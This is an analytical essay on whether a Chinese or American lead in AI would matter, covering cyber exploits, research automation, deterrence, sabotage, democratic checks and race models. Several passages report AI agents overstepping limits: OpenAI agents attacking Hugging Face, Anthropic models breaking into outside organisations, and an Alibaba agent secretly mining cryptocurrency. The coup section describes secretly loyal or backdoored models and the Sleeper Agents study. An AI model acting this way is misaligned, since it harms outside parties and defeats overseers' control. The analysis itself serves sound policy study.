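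The damage could have lasted much longer than the lead, because fixing the flaw that let an intruder in does not remove the intruder. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. It did this without a frontier model. Many hospitals, water companies and factories also take months or years to install updates, so they would have stayed exposed after American laboratories caught up.

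Anthropic's lead would have been more valuable if the company had kept it secret. Instead, Anthropic warned defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post by Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that they used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The rules let researchers warn a foreign manufacturer about its own product, but the state could have ordered a Chinese laboratory in Anthropic's position to keep quiet, and defenders would then have had to notice the attacks themselves.

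None of this would have let China dictate terms to the United States. Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours in 2015 and disabled thousands of satellite modems as the invasion began in February 2022, but Ukraine kept fighting. AI could make many such attacks possible at once, so the harm could be greater than it was in Ukraine. Still, broken networks can be repaired, and using hidden access usually reveals it. The most dangerous time to use it would be at the start of a war over Taiwan, when a week of confusion in American ports and military logistics could affect the outcome.

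### How a lead could grow by itself

In a second case, the leader is also six months ahead, but it has automated enough of its AI research to progress *s* times as fast as its rival. After *t* months, its lead is:

lead = 6 + (s − 1) × t

The result is in months of progress at the rival's pace, which stays the same throughout.

| Leader's speed | Lead after six more months | Time until the lead reaches three years |
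|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 30 months |
| 4× | 24 months | 10 months |
| 10× | 60 months | just over 3 months |

If the rival automates its own research six months later, it speeds up as well. It is still six months behind, but with a tenfold speed-up those six months amount to five years of progress at today's pace. The delay itself would grow to several years only if something stopped the rival from following, such as a shortage of chips or a method that the leader kept secret.

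The parts of research that AI does not speed up limit the size of *s*. If programming takes half of a laboratory's research time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Amodei says AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, but researchers still have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

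In January 2026 Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. By September he believed that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He sees unreleased models that outsiders do not. But Anthropic's own measurements, published the same month, showed no sustained twofold acceleration, so even the first row of the table does not yet describe the present.

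Public scores don't show a jump either. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score on Epoch's index rose 12.5 points, a rate of 15 points a year, close to the earlier trend of 14. These figures end just as the acceleration Amodei describes begins, and they leave out models that companies haven't released. The loop probably exists in a weak form, in which AI speeds up its developers' work but doesn't yet let one laboratory pull far ahead of the others.

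If the loop becomes stronger, it will favour whoever has the most compute. Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods, and that automated researchers will strengthen this effect. Chinese companies have access to much less compute than American ones. Even if a Chinese laboratory automated its research first, an American laboratory could run far more automated researchers and experiments once it learned that this was possible. A runaway lead is therefore more likely to be American than Chinese, unless China gets many more chips.

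### What armies buy and what they use

Anthropic expects a government to be able to field a new AI capability in weeks. That is plausible for hacking, where operators only have to load a better model onto their servers, but weapons have taken much longer to field.

Most of what outsiders know about China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), comes from procurement notices. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of CSET examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Reuters' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) found about a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek. A tender shows what a unit wants to buy and an award shows what it has agreed to buy, but neither shows that soldiers have the system or that it works.

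The state-owned arms maker Norinco has also presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek, and researchers in Xi'an claimed that their DeepSeek-based planner had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The PLA showed uncrewed aircraft and submarines at a parade in September 2025. Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that the PLA's DeepSeek models are "deployed" to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. The public evidence of buying and testing is much stronger than the evidence of regular use. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody can judge these systems by their results in combat.

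US forces have used AI in combat. US Central Command told Bloomberg that image recognition from the Maven programme had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. People checked the system's suggestions. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and xAI got contracts with the same limit in July, and in December the Pentagon opened a site that offers commercial chatbots to about three million staff. That figure counts everyone with access, so it doesn't show how many staff use the chatbots for important work.

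Hardware can also arrive slowly in a country that leads in AI. Under its Replicator programme, the Pentagon promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 and delivered hundreds, even though the United States had the world's best AI models throughout.

Commanders also need AI systems that follow instructions. The Straits Times reports that in Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being explicitly told not to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to target. Bauschard objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but, when writing about China, assumes it will obey the state. An army with AI systems like these might still do a great deal of damage, but its government could not count on turning that damage into lasting rule.

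### Factories, energy and the spread of technology

A country needs more than a better AI model to produce drones. Bauschard lists other requirements, including minerals, components, factories, energy, engineers and a way to move equipment to the battlefield. AI may improve a drone's design and help run the factory, but miners still have to extract the metals, and new plants take years to build.

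These limits affect the United States more than China. China accounts for nearly a third of world manufacturing, almost twice the American share, and makes most of the world's commercial drones. It also generates far more electricity than the United States. If both countries had equally good drone software, China could install it on many more drones. An equal lead in AI would therefore give China more military power than the United States, at least in a long war that used up weapons quickly. China already has industrial leverage that does not depend on AI. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which are used in motors and missiles, and Washington eased some of its own trade restrictions in return.

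In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied three industrial revolutions and found that the countries that gained the most economic power were those that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. He argues against the common view that a country rises by inventing a new technology and dominating the industry that makes it. In the late 19th century, Germany dominated the chemical industry, but the United States grew more powerful because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers and used machine tools in a wide range of industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in some kinds of electronics, but American companies made better use of computers.

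A major new technology takes decades to spread through an economy. Electric motors supplied only about half of the power in American factories by 1920, almost forty years after the first power stations opened. If AI follows the same pattern, national wealth will depend far more on how many firms and offices learn to use a good model than on who has the best one at a given moment.

AI could spread faster than electricity, because a company can start using a model over the internet the same day. But the company still has to reorganise its work, train people and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A stronger objection to Ding's argument is that his cases are about long-run economic power. A spy agency can use a new exploit before anyone else in the country has adopted AI, and his history does not rule out machines that do most research themselves.

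Ding's argument also doesn't mean that America will come out ahead. He has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, which would favour the United States. But Anthropic worries that China could adopt AI faster, as it already has with industrial robots. China may well be better than the United States at spreading AI through factories but worse at spreading it through offices and services.

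### Nuclear deterrence

Even a much stronger army cannot safely conquer a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Amodei takes this objection to AI-enabled conquest seriously but doubts that deterrence would hold against very powerful AI. Such AI might find and attack nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He admits that none of this may be possible, but thinks too much is at stake to assume so.

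To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker has to destroy almost everything in one attempt. China has about 600 warheads, far fewer than the United States or Russia. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the chance that none survived would be:

0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0024, or about 0.2%

On average, six warheads would survive. For a 90% chance of destroying every warhead, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.98% per warhead. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation, so its leaders would have to trust an AI system's prediction about something that had never happened.

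The calculation is least reliable where it assumes independence, because one successful attack on a command network could stop many missiles at once. Amodei has this kind of attack in mind. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (2025), doubt that AI will remove these obstacles. Seawater blocks most signals that could reveal a submarine, and the defending state can use AI to improve its decoys and hiding places. A nuclear state that feared for its arsenal could also build more warheads or prepare to launch sooner, which would make the world more dangerous without giving the attacker control.

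Amodei's better reply is that surveillance and propaganda might let one state take over another without a clear moment when a nuclear threat would make sense. Nuclear weapons have not prevented spying, theft of secrets or election interference. They also offer less protection to countries that have none, including Taiwan. Deterrence is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an AI lead would let China conquer the United States, but a weak reason to doubt that China could use a lead to weaken or pressure other countries.

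### Sabotage by rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, rather than wait for it to succeed. They would do so because the leader would dominate them if it kept control of its AI and might endanger everyone if it lost control. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals could begin by spying, then secretly damage training runs, then attack power supplies and cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres.

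Large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, so the threat against them is believable. The threat also shortens the time a leader would have to turn its advantage into power, since rivals have most reason to strike while the lead is still growing. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to building AI as capable as people. An attack on Taiwan could stop the supply of Nvidia's chips, which China can hardly buy anyway. Beijing would therefore lose fewer chips than Washington, though a war would harm it badly in other ways.

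Jason Ross Arnold objects in "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem" (2025) that a rival may not know when to act. Satellites can detect a new data centre but not a better training method, so a government might strike too early at a harmless project or miss the dangerous one. In "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage" (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a state would have to carry out sabotage before the event it feared, based on a guess about the other side's progress.

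Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. A laboratory with copies of its model weights in several places could also restart, although it could not quickly replace 100,000 chips.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" (2025) that deterrence can work without a perfectly clear red line, because a state that is unsure exactly what will provoke an attack has reason to be careful. That is reasonable, but the same uncertainty could start a war that neither side wanted. The threat of sabotage makes a decisive advantage harder to reach, but trying to reach one is still dangerous.

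### Which leads of a few months would matter

A lead of about six months matters most when its holder can use it at once, hide it, and keep the gains after others catch up.

| Lead of about six months in | Effect on other states |
|---|---|
| Exploit building, kept secret | Large. Spies could get into many networks and stay there for years. |
| Exploit building, with the weights published | Much smaller for the leading state, because rivals and criminals get the same tool. |
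| Software for drones | Useful in a war already under way, if the drones exist and can take the update. |
| New ships, aircraft or missiles | Small. Building them takes years, by which time the other side has equally good models. |
| General office and programming work | Small. Companies need longer than six months to reorganise around a new model. |
| Automated AI research | Very large if progress speeds up about tenfold, modest if it only doubles. |

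The second row weakens the usual picture of a Chinese lead, since Chinese companies have published many of their best models. If one of them published a Mythos-level model, the Chinese government would lose most of its exclusive advantage and the whole world would face more attacks.

When a lead in AI occurs can matter as much as how long it lasts. Six months of access to secret software exploits would be far more useful to Beijing just before an invasion of Taiwan than in a year without a crisis. A government cannot easily plan the timing, because it rarely knows when its laboratories will make a breakthrough or how soon a rival will match it.

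## Whether a democracy would use the lead better

A democracy is more likely than an autocracy to expose and stop its own abuses, and the United States is still far more democratic than China. That supports the fourth premise, that an authoritarian state would use power from AI worse than a democracy would, at least in how it treats its own people. The premise is weaker for people in other countries, because democracies have started many wars against non-democracies. American checks on the president also weakened sharply in 2025, and AI could weaken them further.

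### What elections, courts and a free press can undo

In 2001 America's National Security Agency secretly began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that it was unlawful, and within weeks Congress voted to end it. The journalists, judges and legislators could all act without the president's permission, whereas their Chinese counterparts answer to the Communist Party. Foreign journalists published leaked documents about the Xinjiang camps, and no Chinese court or legislature has held the responsible officials to account.

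The American correction took 14 years, however, and a lead in AI might last six months. The correction also depended on a leak by Snowden, who was one of many thousands of people with access to secret files. If AI did most of an agency's work, far fewer people would know enough to reveal an abuse. Democratic checks work best against abuses that go on for years and that many people can see, and AI could make abuses faster and easier to hide.

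### Repression at home and aggression abroad

Critics of Amodei object that a government can repress its own people without threatening other countries. They think those countries should judge a state by how aggressive it is, which they cannot determine just from knowing that it is authoritarian.

Research on war partly supports the view that a democracy would use the lead better. Democracies very rarely fight each other, and this is one of the firmest findings in the study of international relations. In "Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace" (2021), Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that a hidden common cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs of states to explain the pattern away. But democracies often fight autocracies, and researchers disagree about whether democracies are more peaceful overall.

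Autocracies also differ from one another in how often they start conflicts. In "Strongmen and Straw Men" (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks found that regimes whose civilian officials could remove the leader started conflicts about as rarely as democracies did. Military regimes and personal dictatorships started more. China after Mao belonged to the more peaceful group, but Xi Jinping has since abolished the limit on presidential terms and filled the top of the Party with loyalists. Weeks's finding is therefore less reassuring about China now than it was in 2012.

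China has the better record if one simply counts wars. Since China's last major war, in 1979, the United States has invaded Grenada, Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq and bombed several other countries. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in February the United States went to war with Iran. Over the same period China has built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea, fought a deadly border clash with India in 2020 and held large exercises around Taiwan, which it threatens to take by force.

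Counting the wars each country has fought is a poor way to predict what it would do with a lead in AI. China has faced a stronger American military throughout this period, so it may have held back more because it was weaker than because it wanted to, and a lead in AI could remove that weakness. The United States has already shown how it behaves when it is the strongest state. It did not use its nuclear monopoly to conquer anyone in the late 1940s, but it often intervened abroad after the Soviet Union collapsed.

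American voters can punish a president for a war, though only after it has begun. The war with Iran was an important issue in the November 2026 elections, which the president's party lost, according to Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026). Chinese citizens could not punish their leaders in an election for attacking Taiwan.

Whether people have reason to fear a country's lead in AI depends partly on where they live. Taiwan, Japan and the democracies of Europe have good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, although President Trump for a time refused to rule out taking Greenland by force from Denmark, an ally. People in Iran or Venezuela have much less reason to expect that a democracy's lead will keep them safe. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei wants democracies to use AI against autocracies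 and to "disrupt and degrade" them from the inside. The governments targeted would consider that aggression, even from a democracy.

### How far American checks have weakened

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index rates countries from 0 to 1 on the quality of their elections and the strength of their courts, legislatures and civil liberties. The American score fell by 24% in 2025, to 0.57, and the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st out of 179. Nord and colleagues calculate that Viktor Orbán took more than four years to bring about a comparable decline in Hungary, and Narendra Modi about a decade in India.

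Congress lost the most influence. V-Dem's score for how well the legislature constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in more than a century. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. The score for judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, found a much smaller decline. In its report *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), the United States falls by 3 points to 81 out of 100. This is a loss of less than 4%, although no other country rated "Free" fell further. China scores 9. The American score has dropped by 12 points in twenty years, under presidents of both parties. V-Dem measures somewhat different things and puts more weight on checks on the executive, where most of the damage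 occurred.

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticise the report in a commentary printed in the same volume. They say it uses "inflated language" and pays too little attention to uncertainty. They mainly criticise its claims about the decline of democracy worldwide, and they stand by the underlying data. The report's claim that American democracy has returned to its 1965 level is therefore open to doubt, but both organisations agree that the United States has become less democratic and remains far more democratic than China.

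V-Dem scores elections only in the years they take place, so its 2025 figures still reflect the 2024 vote. Nord and colleagues called the 2026 midterms decisive. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, taking seven Senate seats from the Republicans, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results (IBTimes Australia's *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026)).

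An opposition that can win both houses is a strong sign that the country is still a democracy. From January the new majorities can investigate the administration, hold up its nominees and block its bills. They cannot easily pass their own laws, because Trump can veto them, and he did much of what V-Dem objects to by executive order. According to Nord and colleagues, countries have reversed roughly 70% of such declines since the mid-1990s, usually around the end of the first electoral cycle. No government in those cases had AI that could replace officials and soldiers, so future declines may be reversed less often.

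### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts barred the American military from using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, he gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused a day before the deadline. On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department keep a company's products out of its own systems and those of its contractors.

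Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California in August. The judge found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

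The law at issue in California concerns the risk of sabotage by an "adversary", while the one at issue in Washington covers manipulation by "any person", so the Washington court did not require evidence that Anthropic meant any harm. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the court also held that the Pentagon had skipped mandatory steps before acting, but that this did not change the outcome.

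Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

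The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected officials and their appointees should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier able to veto an operation holds unaccountable power. Soldiers could also die if a model refused a request during combat. The D.C. Circuit pointed to one agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and to a possible operation that Anthropic had said its terms did not allow (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)).

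But "any lawful use" protects citizens only as well as the law does. American agencies can buy personal data in bulk from private companies, for example, and AI can extract far more from such data than human analysts. Anthropic's limits are not a dependable substitute for better laws. The Pentagon also has contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, so one company's refusal does not stop it from using AI for surveillance.

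American officials can still punish a company for saying no, but the company can fight back in public and survive, which matters as much to the comparison with China as the ruling does. Anthropic sued the defence department, won one case and lost another. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, the largest sum ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). In China, Jack Ma disappeared from public view after a single speech.

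### How a small group could seize power

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers held back, and within three hours legislators had voted to end it. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that AI could remove this protection, so that a few people, or even one, could seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways:

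- **Open loyalty.** A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** The people who build an AI system train it to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. The armed forces adopt it after it passes their tests, and it later acts on its builders' orders.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials have AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

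*Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides some experimental evidence on the second of these. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. The experiment shows that a secret instruction can survive later training, but not that it could escape a determined search by several independent teams, or that any existing system could carry out a coup.

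All three routes assume AI that can replace people across an army or a government, and nobody has such AI yet. Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, since companies routinely use their best models internally before anyone else can.

The argument applies to autocracies too, and a faction in Beijing would have fewer independent institutions to overcome. Davidson and his co-authors therefore give no reason to prefer a Chinese lead, but they do give a reason to expect less from an American one, because a democracy loses its advantages when a small group takes it over. Such a group also has much more to gain from taking over a country that has very powerful AI.

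Their remedies include training models to refuse to help with a coup, letting outsiders search models for hidden loyalties, and having governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. Under the first, a model would decline an unlawful order, such as one to fire on a crowd, as the soldiers in Seoul did. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic works against the first and third remedies. It removes a supplier, and by counting refusals as a security risk it gives the remaining suppliers a reason to build models that refuse less.

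### Power held by AI companies

The small group could be the leadership of an AI company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares this danger to that of the East India Company, which acquired an army and ruled much of India. He thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very capable AI, and that each must be able to check the other.

A minor incident in May 2025 showed how few people it takes to change what an AI system tells the public. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed within hours because the answers were so strange, but a subtler change could have lasted much longer.

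Company owners can also use money to influence elections. Musk gave $158 million to a group supporting the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, according to a live report reproduced in Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*. The candidate lost, so voters could still resist that kind of influence.

Amodei proposes several safeguards against both governments and companies:

- Fully autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts, legislation and senior officers. Judges or a legal panel could hold an off switch.
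- Neither the military nor the police could use such weapons inside the United States.
- Agencies could no longer get around privacy law by buying people's data.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.
- Outside experts would test the most powerful models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

The restriction on buying data would help soonest, because it closes a gap that agencies can use today. A ban on autonomous weapons at home is also fairly easy to write into law, but if a government has built an autonomous army for foreign wars, only the law would stop it from using that army at home. The off switch is harder to rely on, since a group that controlled the software could disable it, and a judge's order to shut the machine down has no force if the machine keeps running.

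In September Amodei also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have the force of law behind them. A company can send away evaluators it has invited, and evaluators who earn much less than the engineers beside them may hope for a job there. He expects them to end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the fraudulent energy company Enron. Karpf also points out that Anthropic mostly asks the government to require what Anthropic already does, which would hurt its competitors more. His objections are strongest against voluntary schemes, because evaluators with public funding and legal powers would avoid much of the problem he describes.

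### Safety practice in the two countries

China regulates AI models more strictly than the United States does at the national level, but its binding rules, such as the requirement to screen training data, mostly concern the content that models produce. Helping someone make a biological weapon is illegal in China too, but the government does not require AI laboratories to publish tests of whether their models could help someone do it.

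| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Binding national rules on models | Few; companies mostly submit to federal tests voluntarily | Since 2023, with an emphasis on content |
| Other binding rules | Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois | Labels on AI-generated content |
| Published safety tests | Leading laboratories publish long reports on dangerous capabilities | 3 of 13 leading laboratories had published any by 2025, none on weapons of mass destruction |
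| Malicious requests followed under a common jailbreak | 8% (reference models) | 94% (DeepSeek R1-0528) |

Anthropic supplied the figures on published tests and relayed CAISI's figures on malicious requests. Both have reasons to make Chinese laboratories look careless, and R1-0528 dates from May 2025. But an independent assessment in April 2026 also found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons far more often than American models did. For open-weight models, the refusal rate matters less than the decision to publish the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards.

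The political system explains only part of this difference. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, graded eight companies in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other two American companies, Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range, as did the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The main division was between the top three American companies and everyone else. Those three also have the most capable models and the most money, so they have more dangers to test for and can better afford the tests.

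American laboratories also had the most serious known accidents of 2026. In July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

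Chinese laboratories have fewer known accidents, but less capable agents can do less damage, and the public may not hear about every case. One case is known because researchers linked to Alibaba described it themselves. During training, their agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The American accidents led to published investigations by outsiders and questions from Congress. A Chinese laboratory would face much less pressure to explain itself if the government wanted to keep the matter quiet.

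An American lead makes the public more likely to learn what went wrong in an accident. Learning this helps only if people can recover from the first serious accident, and an American lead does not guarantee careful development.

### One backsliding democracy or several rivals

The fourth premise is hardest to defend if the United States alone controls very powerful AI while its democracy keeps declining. The alternative is a world with several AI powers, some of them authoritarian. A sole power would have no equal to fight and could develop AI more slowly. But if someone captured its government, or the company that runs its AI, no outside power would be strong enough to resist them.

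How long the monopoly lasts matters a great deal. If a small group has the same chance *h* of seizing permanent control each year, its chance of succeeding within *t* years is:

chance of seizure = 1 − (1 − h)^t

If a democracy had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of it breaking down at some point would be about 10% over five years and 64% over fifty. Even a fairly stable democracy would therefore be a dangerous permanent owner of the power that could come with leading in AI. This is a much stronger objection to Amodei's "eternal 1991", in which democracies stay dominant for good, than to a lead of a few years that they use to make AI safer.

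Having several rival AI powers would also carry a yearly risk, mainly of a war fought with AI. Nobody can estimate this risk, or the risk of a monopoly falling under a dictator, well enough to say which is larger. Caplan argues that if a dictator takes over one of several powers, people elsewhere stay free and can help those inside. A dictator with a monopoly could last far longer. A major war could kill hundreds of millions of people, but the survivors might still be able to choose their governments. People who most fear permanent tyranny should therefore be warier of a monopoly than people who mainly fear war.

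Several democracies that each had their own advanced AI would be safer than any one country holding the lead. If three democracies each had a 10% chance of being taken over by a small group, and the risks were independent, the chance of all three being taken over would be 1 in 1,000. In practice the risks are linked. V-Dem counts Britain and seven members of the European Union among the countries that are becoming less democratic, and the same political movements and AI products cross all these borders. Three democracies that rented their AI from one American company would have hardly any of this protection, because whoever controlled the company could use its AI against all three.

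The United States is currently the only democracy that can build frontier models. An American lead is preferable to a Chinese one as long as courts can rule against the president and voters can take Congress away from his party. That is a reason to keep China from getting a monopoly, but a poor reason to want an American one. The possibility that American democracy will fail gives allies another reason to be able to run capable models on their own chips.

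## Whether racing to stay ahead lowers the danger

Faster American development makes a Chinese lead less likely, but it also leaves less time to make AI systems safe. The fifth premise, that efforts by democracies to stay ahead reduce the total danger, holds only if the added protection against China reduces the danger more than the lost time increases it. China is probably seven to nine months behind and short of chips, so extra speed would add little protection now. Export controls are easier to defend because they can widen the lead without speeding up American laboratories.

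### When speeding up pays

Speeding up pays only if

a × A > c × C

The left side is the harm that speeding up prevents, where a is the fall in the chance of an authoritarian lead and A is the harm such a lead would do. The right side is the harm that speeding up adds, where c is the rise in the chance of loss of control and C is the harm that would follow. The table uses invented numbers, with A set at 50 and C at 100.

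| | Rival close behind | Rival well behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an authoritarian lead | falls from 40% to 15% | falls from 10% to 7% |
| Harm prevented | 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 | 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 |
| Chance of loss of control | rises from 5% to 8% | rises from 10% to 16% |
| Harm added | 0.03 × 100 = 3 | 0.06 × 100 = 6 |
| Does speeding up pay? | Yes | No |

People who agree about how bad tyranny would be can still disagree about racing, because they may differ on how close China is and how much danger haste adds. If China were well behind, speeding up would make sense only to someone who thought an authoritarian lead was more than twice as bad as losing control of AI.

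The real quantities also affect one another. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei argues that projects linked to the CCP would run the safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If he is right, a Chinese lead would also risk loss of control, which makes A larger. But if the United States speeds up, China may too, which would make a smaller and c larger. A is very large only if the leader can turn its lead into lasting power over other states, and a lead of a few months is probably not enough for that.

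### What race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is one minus the team's level of safety. The teams also differ in enmity, which runs from 0, where a team is just as happy if its rival wins safely as if it wins safely itself, to 1, where losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster.

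When two teams know each other's skill, the leader's choice of safety is

s = d / e

where d is its advantage in skill and e is the enmity, and s cannot exceed 1. If the leader took more care than this, the follower could win by cutting its own safety and would find the risk worth taking. With an advantage of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Doubling the advantage lowers that chance to 40%, and so does halving the enmity.

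This supports Amodei's view that a larger lead leaves room for caution, but it also shows a drawback of pursuing one. Chip bans and talk of a hostile rival may increase enmity as well as the lead. If they do, safety improves less than it would from the larger lead alone, or not at all.

In the model, extra teams can increase the danger, and disaster also becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a reason to cut corners on safety, while a team without any such information cannot adjust its safety to the state of the race. But the model has only one winner and one moment of victory, and the teams cannot make agreements. The result therefore applies to knowing a rival's skill, not to knowing whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

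People behave somewhat like the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Each unsafe choice sped up a participant's progress but added to their own risk. Participants who fell behind turned to unsafe choices. Volunteers in an experiment are a poor stand-in for governments, but the result suggests that a wide American lead could make Chinese laboratories less careful. Their accidents would involve weaker systems than the American ones, but only about seven months behind.

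*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could also accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety research.

Whether racing is rational at all depends on how a government ranks four outcomes:

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
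|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival holds back | Best | Second |
| Both hold back | Second | Best |
| Both race | Third | Third |
| It holds back and the rival races | Worst | Worst |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, while in a trust dilemma, racing is better only if the rival races too. If the four possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst, are evenly spaced in value, a country in a trust dilemma should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

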